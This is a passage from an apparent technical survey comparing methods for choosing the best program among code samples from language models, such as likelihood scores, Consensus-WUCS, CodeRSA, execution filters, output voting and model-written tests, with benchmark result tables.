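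In this example, each name, each keyword and `''.join` counts as one token, and the remaining punctuation doesn't count. Suppose `if`, `not` and `t` have probability 0.8 wherever they occur, `''.join` has 0.7, and all other tokens have 0.9. All three candidates share five tokens, which add 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 to each pair. A and C also share the three filter tokens, which add 3 × 0.8² = 1.92, and B and C share `''.join`, which adds 0.7² = 0.49. The table omits the division by |V| because it is the same for every candidate.

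| Candidate | Average agreement | Geometric mean of token probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, returns a list | 5.01 | 0.872 | 4.37 |
| B, no filter | 4.30 | 0.868 | 3.73 |
| C, correct | 5.26 | 0.856 | 4.50 |

Ranking by the mean would pick A, while Consensus-WUCS picks C by a small margin. If `''.join` had a probability of 0.5, C's score would fall to 4.27 and A would win.

Each distinct token counts only once, so fifty nearly identical `print` lines in a program add little to its agreement with other candidates. This probably explains why the method works better than the mean on large pools. When Jain and colleagues increased the number of samples on MBPP from 5 to 100, the accuracy of Consensus-WUCS held steady, while that of the mean soon fell below random selection.

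The score also ignores the order of tokens. `a - b` and `b - a` contain the same tokens, so the score can separate a correct subtraction from a reversed one only through small differences in the tokens' probabilities. And because the score rewards agreement, if most of the candidates make the same mistake, it ranks programs with that mistake higher.

Longer candidates have an advantage, because a program with more distinct tokens has more chances to match the other candidates. Jain and colleagues kept this advantage deliberately, to counter the repetitive programs that language models tend to produce. With codex-davinci-002 on HumanEval, dividing out the size of the token weights cut the accuracy of WUCS from 55.8% to 46.2%. Ranking by token diversity alone, with no comparison between candidates, reached 51.0%, compared with 43.5% for random selection. More than half of WUCS's gain over random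 selection on HumanEval could therefore have come from favouring varied programs. On MBPP, however, diversity alone did worse than random selection, while WUCS still gained about five points.

### Results on older models

Jain and colleagues used three Codex models and two of Meta's first Llama models. They drew 125 samples per task and averaged their results over 50 random pools of 25. The next table gives the percentage of correct picks on HumanEval.

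| Model | Random | Mean | UCS | WUCS | Consensus-WUCS | Coder-Reviewer, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-davinci-002 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| codex-davinci-001 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| code-cushman | 31.1 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-13B | 14.2 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 18.1 |
| Llama-30B | 20.7 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 24.1 |

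Consensus-WUCS beats the mean by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Most of the gain over random selection doesn't require token probabilities, since plain overlap does about as well as the mean for the Codex models and better for the Llama models. Adding token probabilities to plain overlap gains another 1.0 to 4.3 points. Consensus-WUCS also raises the mean reciprocal rank of correct programs, from 0.604 with the mean to 0.633 for codex-davinci-002 and from 0.221 to 0.250 for Llama-13B.

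Consensus-WUCS also beat both random selection and the mean for every model on the two versions of MBPP. It beat normalized Coder-Reviewer in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Coder-Reviewer was ahead in seven of the nine combinations with Codex models, and Consensus-WUCS in five of the six with Llama models. Consensus-WUCS takes much less computation than Coder-Reviewer because it can reuse the token probabilities from generation instead of running the model again.

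When completions are short, several samples are often identical, so a vote can count exact matches. *CARET* (2026) uses this for code completion inside a repository. If enough samples agree, it returns the most common one. Otherwise, it inserts each distinct candidate, measures the probability the model gives to the code after the cursor, and combines this with the candidate's share of the votes. This resembles reverse likelihood, with the code after the cursor in place of the description. If a candidate uses the wrong name for a variable, later lines that use the right name become less probable. The vote share guards against a fluent candidate that the model rarely produced.

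### Asking what else the user might have said

Cao and colleagues' CodeRSA compares candidates through descriptions of what they do. It is named after the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener considers why the speaker chose those words over others. For example, someone who wanted a function that multiplies two numbers would be unlikely to ask for "the product of the first even and odd number of a given list", so the extra detail is evidence against a program that only multiplies.

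In the framework, a literal listener gives each program c a probability under a description I. A speaker who has c in mind then prefers descriptions that would lead this listener to c:

P_speaker(I | c) = P_listener(c | I) / Σ_I′ P_listener(c | I′)

The sum runs over the infinitely many descriptions the speaker could have used. CodeRSA sums only over descriptions of the sampled candidates, on the theory that the model writes programs for different readings of an ambiguous request.

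The method works as follows:

1. Sample n candidates c₁, …, c_n from the user's description I₀.
2. For each candidate, have the model write a description I₁, …, I_n of what the code does. The prompt tells it not to guess what the code was meant to do.
3. Compute L(I, c), the sum log-probability of each candidate under each description, including the user's. Ten candidates and eleven descriptions give 110 scores.
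4. For every pair of candidates, compute the margin

   Δij = [L(I₀, c_i) − L(I_j, c_i)] − [L(I₀, c_j) − L(I_i, c_j)]

Candidate i beats candidate j if the margin Δij is positive and loses if it is negative. A margin of zero counts as half a win. Each candidate's win rate is its number of wins divided by n − 1, and its average support is its average log-probability across the descriptions. The reranker standardizes both quantities within the pool by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then picks the candidate with the highest sum.

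The first bracket in the margin measures how much better the user's description fits c_i than the rival's description does. The second bracket measures the same for c_j. A candidate wins by fitting the user's description specifically, even if its overall probability is lower.

The request about the first even and odd number is a task from MBPP+. Suppose candidate A takes two numbers and multiplies them, while candidate B finds the right numbers in the list first. The invented scores are:

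| Candidate | Under the user's description | Under A's description | Under B's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, multiplies two numbers | −23 | −12 | −25 |
| B, correct program | −37 | −52 | −34 |

A's sum log-probability is −23 under the user's description and −25 under B's, a difference of 2. B's is −37 under the user's description and −52 under A's, a difference of 15. B therefore wins by a margin of 15 − 2 = 13, although A has the higher sum log-probability under the user's description.

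A leads on average support, however, with −18.5 over the two written descriptions against −43 for B. With only two candidates, standardizing gives the leader +1 and the other −1 however large the lead, so the two terms cancel and the candidates tie.

A larger pool can break the tie because it shows how large each lead is. Suppose ten candidates have nine wins, eight wins, and so on down to none. The standard deviation of the win rate is then about 0.32, so a candidate with nine wins has a standardized win rate of 1.57 and one with four wins has −0.17. The candidate with four wins can outrank the one with nine only if its average support is more than 1.74 standard deviations higher.

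Cao and colleagues report results for two of Llama-3-8B's candidates on this task. The correct program won all nine of its comparisons with other candidates, and the one that only multiplies won four. CodeRSA selected the correct program, while the summed forward log-likelihood and the summed Coder-Reviewer score selected the other one. The Coder-Reviewer totals imply that the correct program scored 10.7 higher on reverse log-likelihood, which was not enough to offset scoring 13.6 lower on forward log-likelihood.

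The margin resembles the mutual-information score from the previous section, which penalizes a program for being probable without any description. CodeRSA instead penalizes it for being probable under a rival program's description. This test is more demanding because a program can be specific to multiplication in general and still not do what the user requested.

In the first version of the method, from 2025, Cao and colleagues scored each candidate without contests. They divided its log-probability under the user's description by the sum of its log-probabilities under all the descriptions, and reversed the sign. Doubling a program's length roughly doubles both numbers, so length had little effect on the ratio. In the 2026 version, length mostly cancels within each bracket of the margin, but not in the average support, which still tends to favour short programs.

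### Four models and three benchmarks

Cao and colleagues tested the revised method on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench with four open-weight models. They sampled ten candidates per task at a temperature of 1.2 and repeated this with five random seeds. All methods ranked the same pools. The table gives the average percentage of correct picks. Coder-Reviewer here is the summed form.

| Benchmark | Model | Sum | Coder-Reviewer | Consensus-WUCS | CodeRSA |
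|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 52.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-70B | 52.2 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 77.6 | 69.6 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
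| MBPP+ | Llama-3-70B | 63.9 | 65.0 | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-8B | 10.1 | 12.8 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.7 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 45.0 | 44.9 | 46.7 | 45.4 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-70B | 37.1 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 39.5 |

CodeRSA has the highest average in 10 of the 12 settings. Its average lead is 5.4 points over the sum, 4.7 over Coder-Reviewer and 3.2 over Consensus-WUCS. Consensus-WUCS beats it in the other two settings, both with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, by 0.2 points on MBPP+ and 1.3 on BigCodeBench.

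Each of the older scores does worse than random selection in at least one setting. The sum beats random selection in 10 of the 12 settings but does about 5 points worse with Llama-3-8B on BigCodeBench. Coder-Reviewer also does about 5 points worse than random selection with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on MBPP+, where random selection gets about 74.3%. Consensus-WUCS does 0.8 points worse with Llama-3-70B on BigCodeBench, where random selection gets 36.9%. CodeRSA beats random selection in all three of these settings.

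Some of the leads are small compared with the variation between seeds, which has standard deviations of 0.3 to 3.0 points. Cao and colleagues therefore applied McNemar's test, which counts only tasks where one method is right and the other wrong, to each seed separately. CodeRSA's advantage was statistically significant in 27 of 60 comparisons with Coder-Reviewer and 29 of 60 with Consensus-WUCS. Ten of the 27 came from two settings, MBPP+ with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and BigCodeBench with Llama-3-8B, where the advantage was significant for all five seeds. On HumanEval+ with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, CodeRSA had no significant lead over Coder-Reviewer for any seed.

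### Two weak signals that work together

Neither part of CodeRSA performs especially well alone. On HumanEval+, ranking by average support did worse than random selection for all four models. The next table compares the win rate alone with the sum and the complete method, in the four settings where Cao and colleagues examined it most closely.

| Benchmark | Model | Sum | Win rate alone | CodeRSA |
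|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 40.1 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.9 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 36.2 | 44.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 | 68.8 | 76.5 |

The win rate is worse than the sum in three of the four settings, but adding average support to the win rate raises accuracy by 7.7 to 8.4 points, plausibly because the two scores' errors offset each other. An odd program can win contests because it is extremely improbable under its rivals' descriptions, but average support penalizes that improbability. Average support alone favours short, generic programs, which tend to lose contests.

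The details of the combination matter less. When Cao and colleagues varied the weights of the two terms, the best setting gained at most 0.26 points over equal weights. Averaging the raw margins instead of counting wins made the pairwise part 1.0 to 1.9 points worse, presumably because a few very large margins can dominate an average.

Applying the speaker formula directly to all eleven descriptions worked less well than the contests. With the two small models, this simpler version, which starts from the candidates' probabilities under the user's description, scored 42.6% and 50.4% on HumanEval+ and 41.6% and 74.4% on MBPP+. These scores are close to Coder-Reviewer's and 2.1 to 9.5 points below CodeRSA's. The result suggests that alternative descriptions aren't enough by themselves and that much depends on how the scores are compared.

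The method also depends on the descriptions the model writes. Cao and colleagues checked 400 of them by hand and judged 70.3% correct, 24.0% partly correct and 5.8% wrong. They considered 84.8% specific enough to distinguish a candidate from similar ones. Two other wordings of the prompt changed accuracy by up to 2.1 points, but CodeRSA remained more accurate than Coder-Reviewer and Consensus-WUCS in all four settings.

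One model can compare candidates that another model wrote. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the descriptions and scored the candidates from Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 48.7% on HumanEval+ and from 44.6% to 45.8% on MBPP+. When Llama-3-8B did the same for Qwen2.5-7B's candidates, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on HumanEval+ and rose by 0.4 points on MBPP+. The method therefore doesn't seem to rely on quirks in how a model scores its own output, at least for these two models.

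### What the comparison costs

In Cao and colleagues' measurements, CodeRSA took 3.16 seconds per task, about 14 times as long as the sum (0.22 seconds), while Coder-Reviewer took 0.42 seconds. CodeRSA requires the model to write ten descriptions, and the number of scores grows with the square of the pool size, from 110 for ten candidates to 420 for twenty.

In a single-seed test by Cao and colleagues, using Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+, CodeRSA's accuracy rose from 42.1% with two candidates to 53.4% with twenty, while the other rerankers improved only modestly. A larger pool gives CodeRSA more descriptions to compare, so it plausibly benefits more than scores that judge each candidate alone.

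Ranking the pool by Coder-Reviewer first and applying CodeRSA only to the best few candidates saves time. The next table shows the effect of keeping three or five of the ten candidates.

| Benchmark | Model | Top 3 | Top 5 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 43.9 | 45.4 | 44.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

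Keeping five candidates lowers accuracy by at most half a point and sometimes raises it, perhaps because the filter removes distracting programs. The first ranking takes 20 scores and comparing the five candidates takes another 25, for a total of 45 instead of 110. The model also writes only five descriptions.

### The missing comparison with the mean

Cao and colleagues compare CodeRSA with the sum log-probability but not with the mean, and none of their additional experiments tests a length-normalized score. Their results show that CodeRSA usually beats the sum, but not whether it beats the best form of forward likelihood.

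The even-and-odd task shows why the difference between sum and mean could matter. The incorrect program's log-probabilities summed to −23.06 and the correct program's to −36.67, so the correct program would have the higher mean if it had more than 1.59 times as many tokens. That seems likely, since the correct program has to search a list twice while the incorrect one only multiplies its two inputs. Ranking by the mean might still have picked some third candidate, but it would probably have avoided this mistake with a fraction of the computation.

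The sum's poor result with Llama-3-8B on BigCodeBench may have a similar cause. Tasks there often require several function calls, so a bias towards short programs could favour candidates that leave some out. The mean doesn't have that bias, although it might do badly for other reasons.

Results for Consensus-WUCS give some indirect evidence that CodeRSA beats the mean. Consensus-WUCS, which has the mean as one of its factors, beat the mean on all three code benchmarks with every Codex and Llama model in the older tests, and CodeRSA beat Consensus-WUCS in 10 of the 12 settings here. If Consensus-WUCS also beats the mean on the newer models, CodeRSA's lead over the mean in those 10 settings would be at least as large as its lead over Consensus-WUCS. But nobody has reported how Consensus-WUCS compares with the mean on these pools, and it did worse than the sum in 4 of the 12 settings.

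The same gap affects Coder-Reviewer. Cao and colleagues use only its summed form, although the normalized form had the larger average gain on HumanEval in 2022. Testing both normalized scores would only require dividing the existing sums by token counts, with no new samples or model passes.

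## Combining likelihood with execution results

The scores so far treat a program as text. Running the candidates shows what they do. If the user supplies an input, a selector can discard programs that crash and compare the outputs of the rest. If the user also supplies the expected output, the selector can discard programs that give a wrong answer. This leaves fewer candidates to rank by likelihood, so the ranking may improve the selection less.

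### Removing programs that crash

The executability filter runs every candidate and drops those that raise an error. Any of the earlier scores can then rank the rest. The filter needs no expected outputs, but it usually needs an input, because many errors in a Python function appear only when the function runs. On HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues used the first test in each problem's docstring. For SQL, the database is the input. Shi and colleagues also rejected programs that ran for more than ten seconds or used more than 128 GB of memory. For shell commands, both groups checked only whether a parser could read them.

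With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, the filter raised accuracy from 38.7% to 45.1% for the sum, from 56.5% to 60.2% for the mean, and from 57.8% to 62.5% for the normalized Coder-Reviewer score. It also raised the accuracy of random selection, from 44.0% to 49.2%. The next table shows the average change in percentage points across the eight models in the 2022 study.

| Benchmark | Random | Sum | Mean | Coder-Reviewer, summed | Coder-Reviewer, normalized |
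|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +2.4 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +3.2 | +2.3 |
| MBPP sanitized | +2.7 | +2.6 | +1.7 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Plotting | +5.5 | +3.5 | +3.6 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| MBPP | +4.9 | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| Spider | +9.5 | +6.0 | +8.1 | +7.7 | +8.8 |

In most cases, filtering out programs that crash helps random selection at least as much as it helps the ranked picks. Likelihood already ranks some crashing programs low, so it loses part of its advantage once the filter removes them. On Spider, the sum's average lead over random selection falls from 10.9 points to 7.4 with the filter.

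The filter helps most when many candidates crash. If a pool of 25 has ten correct programs and five that crash, removing the five raises the accuracy of random selection from 40% to 50%. On Spider, the filter raised CodeGen-16B's random-selection score from 13.6% to 25.6%, which suggests that nearly half of its queries failed to run. It raised code-davinci-002's score only from 62.8% to 65.2%.

On the plotting questions, the accuracy of the summed Coder-Reviewer score fell from 63.0% to 58.3% with code-davinci-002 and from 33.7% to 16.4% with InCoder-6B. This is odd, because removing wrong programs shouldn't lower the accuracy of a score computed separately for each candidate. If the top candidate is correct, it stays on top, and if it crashes, the next one may be correct.

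The other results don't fit either of two possible explanations for the drop, that the filter removed some correct programs or that it let more high-scoring wrong ones into each pool of 25. With InCoder-6B, the filter raised the accuracy of random selection only from 19.9% to 21.9%, so roughly one program in eleven crashed, too few to halve the accuracy of a ranking. Accuracy fell in only six of the study's 240 comparisons of this kind outside NL2Bash, all for this score on the plotting questions.

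A calculation error is a more likely cause of the drop, which Zhang and colleagues don't comment on. After filtering, the summed Coder-Reviewer result is within one percentage point of the plain sum for six of the eight models, as if the reverse score had almost no weight. The normalized form uses the same reverse probabilities, yet it rose from 64.9% to 68.0% for code-davinci-002 with the filter, so the drop is a poor reason to avoid filtering for plotting code.

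### Choosing the most common output

Programs that run can still give different answers, and a selector can treat the most common answer as the most likely to be right. Shi and colleagues call their version of this idea MBR-EXEC, after minimum Bayes risk, the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. The procedure is:

1. Run every candidate on the available inputs. Shi and colleagues mostly used one input per task.
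2. Compare each pair of candidates. The loss is 0 if their outputs match on every input and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes matches nothing, not even another program that crashes.
3. Add up each candidate's losses against the rest of the pool and keep the candidates with the lowest total.
4. If several are left, return the one with the highest sum log-probability.

For programs that run, this amounts to a vote in which each program counts toward the output it produces. The vote adds up support that a language model has spread over many ways of writing the same program, which forward likelihood cannot do.

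The function from the first section that returns the decimal part of a number shows how much the result depends on the inputs. Suppose the pool contains five programs:

| Program | Output for 1.25 | Output for 1.75 | Output for −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: `math.modf(num)[0]` | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| P2: `num - int(num)` | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| P3: `num % 1` | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P4: `num - math.floor(num)` | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
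| P5: `num - round(num)` | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the only input is 1.25, all five programs agree, and the choice depends entirely on likelihood. Adding 1.75 separates P5, which is wrong, from the other four. Adding −1.25 splits those four into two pairs, one for each reading of the request, and likelihood breaks the tie.

MBR-EXEC regularly uses likelihood to break ties. Programs with the same outputs have the same total loss, so unless only one program produces the winning outputs, likelihood chooses among those that do. This choice matters when programs that agree on the visible inputs differ on the hidden tests, which happens less often with more inputs. On MBPP, Shi and colleagues found that two or three inputs clearly beat one, but three were not significantly better than two.

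Shi and colleagues' 2022 experiments used code-davinci-001, with 25 samples per task at a temperature of 0.3. On Spider, MBR-EXEC reached 63.6%, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding and 48.5% for a single sample. It also beat reranking by summed or mean log-likelihood on MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash, with the clearest advantage on MBPP and Spider. However, only MBR-EXEC excluded crashing programs in those comparisons. When Shi and colleagues removed these programs before applying the other methods too, summed log-likelihood beat MBR-EXEC on Spider at every pool size.

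Zhang and colleagues applied the filter throughout their comparison. The next table gives the average percentage of correct picks across their eight models.

| Benchmark | Random | Sum | Mean | Coder-Reviewer, summed | Coder-Reviewer, normalized | MBR-EXEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 31.0 |
| MBPP sanitized | 41.1 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 47.1 |
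| Plotting | 34.0 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 43.1 | 34.4 |
| MBPP | 35.6 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 42.4 |
| Spider | 37.8 | 45.2 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 43.9 | 44.6 |

On both versions of MBPP, MBR-EXEC beats the summed and the mean log-likelihood for all eight models, but on HumanEval it beats both for only three. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, it scores 50.5%, barely above random selection and almost ten points below the mean log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues blame the quality of the HumanEval inputs. Many HumanEval functions return only true or false, so wrong programs can easily agree on the same answer.

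On the plotting questions, figures were compared pixel by pixel, so two correct plots with different colours or fonts counted as different answers. This may explain why MBR-EXEC hardly beat random selection.

On NL2Bash, MBR-EXEC cannot compare real outputs, and its BLEU score is within 0.2 of that of ranking by summed log-likelihood for each of the Codex and InCoder models. MBR-EXEC probably selected most of these programs using its likelihood tie-break.

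### Weighting the votes

Likelihood can also serve as a vote's weight, but this can count the same evidence twice. A more probable program tends to appear more often in the pool, so a plain count already reflects its probability. At a temperature of 1, an output's expected vote count is n · Σ p(y), where n is the pool size and the sum covers all programs y that produce the output. Weighting each vote by p(y) changes the expected total to n · Σ p(y)².

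Squaring the probabilities favours outputs that come from one very probable program. In the earlier example, ten versions of a correct program each had a probability of 6%, and one wrong program had 10%. The correct output leads by 6 to 1 in a plain vote, but by only 3.6 to 1 in a weighted one. Removing duplicates and then adding the probabilities avoids the double counting, although it misses any program the model didn't sample.

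Weighting votes by the whole program's probability also brings back the preference for short programs. In the three-candidate example, the bare `return` was about 33 times as probable as the correct program, so it would take more than 33 equally improbable correct programs to outvote it. If the weight is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the bare `return` gets 0.22 and the correct program gets 0.67, so one correct program is enough.

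Li and colleagues tested a related combination, multiplying each candidate's share of the votes by that candidate's geometric mean. To compute the votes, they ran the candidates on the inputs of all the hidden tests, without using the expected outputs. For CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, the multiplication changed accuracy from 49.5% to 49.4% on HumanEval+, from 57.8% to 58.1% on sanitized MBPP with the larger test suites, and from 23.7% to 24.2% on LiveCodeBench. Likelihood seems to add very little to the vote when there are many outputs to compare.

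### Giving credit for partial agreement

MBR-EXEC treats two programs that differ on one input out of fifty as if they had nothing in common. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* gives them partial credit. Its method, SRank, first groups the programs whose outputs are all identical. The overlap between groups i and j is the share of the M inputs on which they agree:

I_ij = (1 / M) · (number of inputs where groups i and j give the same output)

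The score of group i is then

R_i = Σ_j I_ij · V_j

where V_j measures how much support group j has, such as the number of programs in it. A group scores well if it is large or if it behaves much like other large groups.

In the table of five programs, P1 and P2 form one group, P3 and P4 another, and P5 a third. The first two groups agree on two of the three inputs. P5 agrees with the first group on two inputs and with the second on one. With group size as V, the scores are:

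- P1 and P2: 2 + (2/3) · 2 + (2/3) · 1 = 4.0
- P3 and P4: 2 + (2/3) · 2 + (1/3) · 1 = 3.67
- P5: 1 + (2/3) · 2 + (1/3) · 2 = 3.0

The first group wins, so the method no longer needs likelihood to choose between the two readings. But P5, which is incorrect, decides the result. Partial agreement uses more of the evidence, including some from incorrect programs.

When group size is the only measure of support, SRank is essentially MBR-EXEC with a loss equal to the share of inputs on which two programs differ. Shi and colleagues tried that loss on MBPP with up to three inputs and found no significant difference from the strict version. SRank has the language model write many more inputs, so there is more partial agreement to measure. Across six models, adding overlap to group size raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on HumanEval and 0.5 on sanitized MBPP.

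The method relies on wrong programs disagreeing with each other more than correct ones do. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* checked this by drawing pairs of programs with identical outputs. Both programs were wrong in 17% to 37% of these pairs, depending on the model, and in 26% on average. Agreement is therefore good but imperfect evidence of correctness.

The same paper tested likelihood as the measure of support, giving each group the score of its best program. Ranking groups by the mean got 57.2% on HumanEval, and adding overlap raised this to 62.7%. The increase was smaller for normalized Coder-Reviewer, from 62.7% to 63.3%. On sanitized MBPP, adding overlap raised the result by 2.8 points with the mean and 2.0 with Coder-Reviewer.

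These results show that adding overlap improves on likelihood alone, but they don't directly show whether adding likelihood improves on overlap alone. The paper doesn't name the model in this test, though the scores suggest code-davinci-002. If so, overlap alone got 62.8% on HumanEval and 57.5% on sanitized MBPP, and adding the mean made no difference on HumanEval and gained 2.0 points on sanitized MBPP.

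### Showing the user several outputs

Output groups are also useful when a tool can show the user more than one program. *From Words to Code* ranks candidates by mean log-probability, removes those that fail to run, and groups the rest by output. It then takes the highest-ranked program from each group in turn, so the first few suggestions give different results. This last step doesn't change the top suggestion, so it helps only if the user looks at the others.

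In one of the paper's examples, the model had to write a program in Power Query M, a data-processing language used in Excel, to trim one character from the end of every entry in a table column. The correct program was tenth in the model's original order. Ranking by the mean moved it to fifth, and removing programs that failed moved it to fourth. Grouping then moved it to third, because a program above it duplicated another's output.

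The method had the model predict the output table directly and raised the score of any program that produced that table, so that the correct program would rank first. A wrong prediction could promote a wrong program, but the model may not make the same mistake in both tasks, because predicting an output is different from writing a program.

### Tests written by the model

A model can write many tests by choosing inputs and predicting their outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used such tests to select programs in *CODET*. Their prompt follows the function header with a placeholder body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word `assert`, which the model continues with an input and an expected output. They first removed any examples from the description so that the model couldn't copy real tests.

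Some generated tests are wrong, so the method, CodeT, doesn't require a program to pass them all. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

The paper illustrates this with a function that should square a number. The model writes five tests, of which three are correct (1² = 1, 2² = 4 and 0² = 0) and two are wrong (1² = 2 and 3² = 6). Two programs square the number and pass the three correct tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program doubles the number. It passes four tests, including both wrong ones, but it is alone in its group and scores 1 × 4 = 4. Counting passed tests alone would have selected the doubling program.

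With code-davinci-002 and 100 samples per task, CodeT scored 65.8% on HumanEval and 67.7% on sanitized MBPP. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compare these results with baselines of 47.0% and 58.1%. Those baselines appear to come from greedy decoding, because *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* lists nearly the same figures as greedy results. That paper also lists 37.1% and 47.5% for random selection from the same samples, so CodeT beats random selection by about 29 points on HumanEval and 20 on MBPP.

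The expected outputs help select correct programs. Without them, grouping the programs by their outputs on the same generated inputs and choosing the largest group scored 55.1% on HumanEval and 62.0% on sanitized MBPP. On CodeContests, a benchmark of much harder competition problems, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%, even with 1,000 samples per problem.

SRank's measure of support for a group can likewise include the number of generated tests the group passes. The next table gives the percentage of correct picks on HumanEval.

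| Model | Random | Greedy | Coder-Reviewer | CodeT | SRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-34B | 59.9 | 68.9 | – | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 45.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| CodeGen2.5-Instruct | 26.7 | 28.1 | 45.6 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| StarCoder | 32.6 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 37.1 | 47.0 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 69.7 |
| CodeGen-16B | 22.8 | 29.7 | 42.6 | 36.7 | 43.1 |

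The last two Coder-Reviewer figures match those that Zhang and colleagues reported for the better of their two forms. They used different samples and applied the executability filter with an input from the problem's own examples, which CodeT doesn't use. They acknowledge that this makes their comparison with CodeT uneven. In that comparison, the better form beat CodeT in five of six combinations of model and benchmark.

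CodeT beats Coder-Reviewer by 9 to 12 points for the three models in the middle of the table that have a Coder-Reviewer figure. For two of them, Coder-Reviewer does worse than greedy decoding. These results suggest that generated tests are a stronger signal than likelihood, at least for short Python functions whose outputs are easy to predict.

The gains were much smaller with Claude 3 Opus, a far stronger model from 2024. Random selection scored 78.0% on HumanEval, CodeT 77.4% and SRank 79.2%. The paper notes that the samples varied little, which left the selectors few alternatives.

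CodeT returns any program from its best group, so likelihood could be used to choose which one. Programs that pass the same tests may still behave differently, because they can fail the same test with different outputs or differ in ways the tests don't detect. In one such group for a function that computes a triangle's area, one program rounds the result to two decimal places and the others don't. Likelihood would help only if it tends to rank correct programs above incorrect ones that pass the same tests.

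### Tests supplied with the task

If the user supplies a few trusted tests, the selector can discard every candidate that fails any of them. Li and colleagues measured this filter alone and combined with the mean and with output agreement. They break ties by taking the earliest candidate in the pool, so the filter alone effectively picks at random among the programs that pass.

The next table gives the percentage of correct picks from pools of 50. Results use the larger test suites, except on LiveCodeBench, which has its own tests. "Agreement" is MBR-EXEC using the hidden tests' inputs.

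| Model and benchmark | Random | Mean | Filter | Filter + mean | Filter + agreement | All three | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval+ | 30.2 | 38.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP sanitized | 41.9 | 42.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B, LiveCodeBench | 13.3 | 16.3 | 29.6 | 32.5 | 38.7 | 33.4 | 44.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B, HumanEval+ | 31.1 | 45.6 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 82.4 |
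| CodeLlama-13B, MBPP sanitized | 43.5 | 47.2 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 65.1 | 71.8 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, MBPP sanitized | 58.6 | 58.9 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

The filter alone raises accuracy by 14 to 32 points over random selection, while the mean alone raises it by 0 to 15. After filtering, using the mean raises accuracy by at most 2.9 points in five of the seven settings and lowers it slightly in the other two.

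Agreement is far more useful at this stage, closing between 63% and 83% of the gap between the filter and the oracle. This setting is generous, because users rarely have the inputs of the tests used to evaluate the program. A small number of inputs may be enough, though, since Li and colleagues found that about 20 were enough on HumanEval+ and five on sanitized MBPP.

Adding the geometric mean to both other signals changes accuracy by at most 0.6 points in six settings, but on LiveCodeBench it lowers accuracy from 38.7% to 33.4%. Li and colleagues don't explain this drop. It may occur because few programs pass the tests for hard problems, which leaves output groups so small that a difference in likelihood can reverse the vote. For example, a program with three votes and a geometric mean of 0.5 scores 1.5, while one with two votes and a mean of 0.8 scores 1.6. Using likelihood only to break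 ties, as MBR-EXEC does, prevents such reversals.

### A verifier that sees the result

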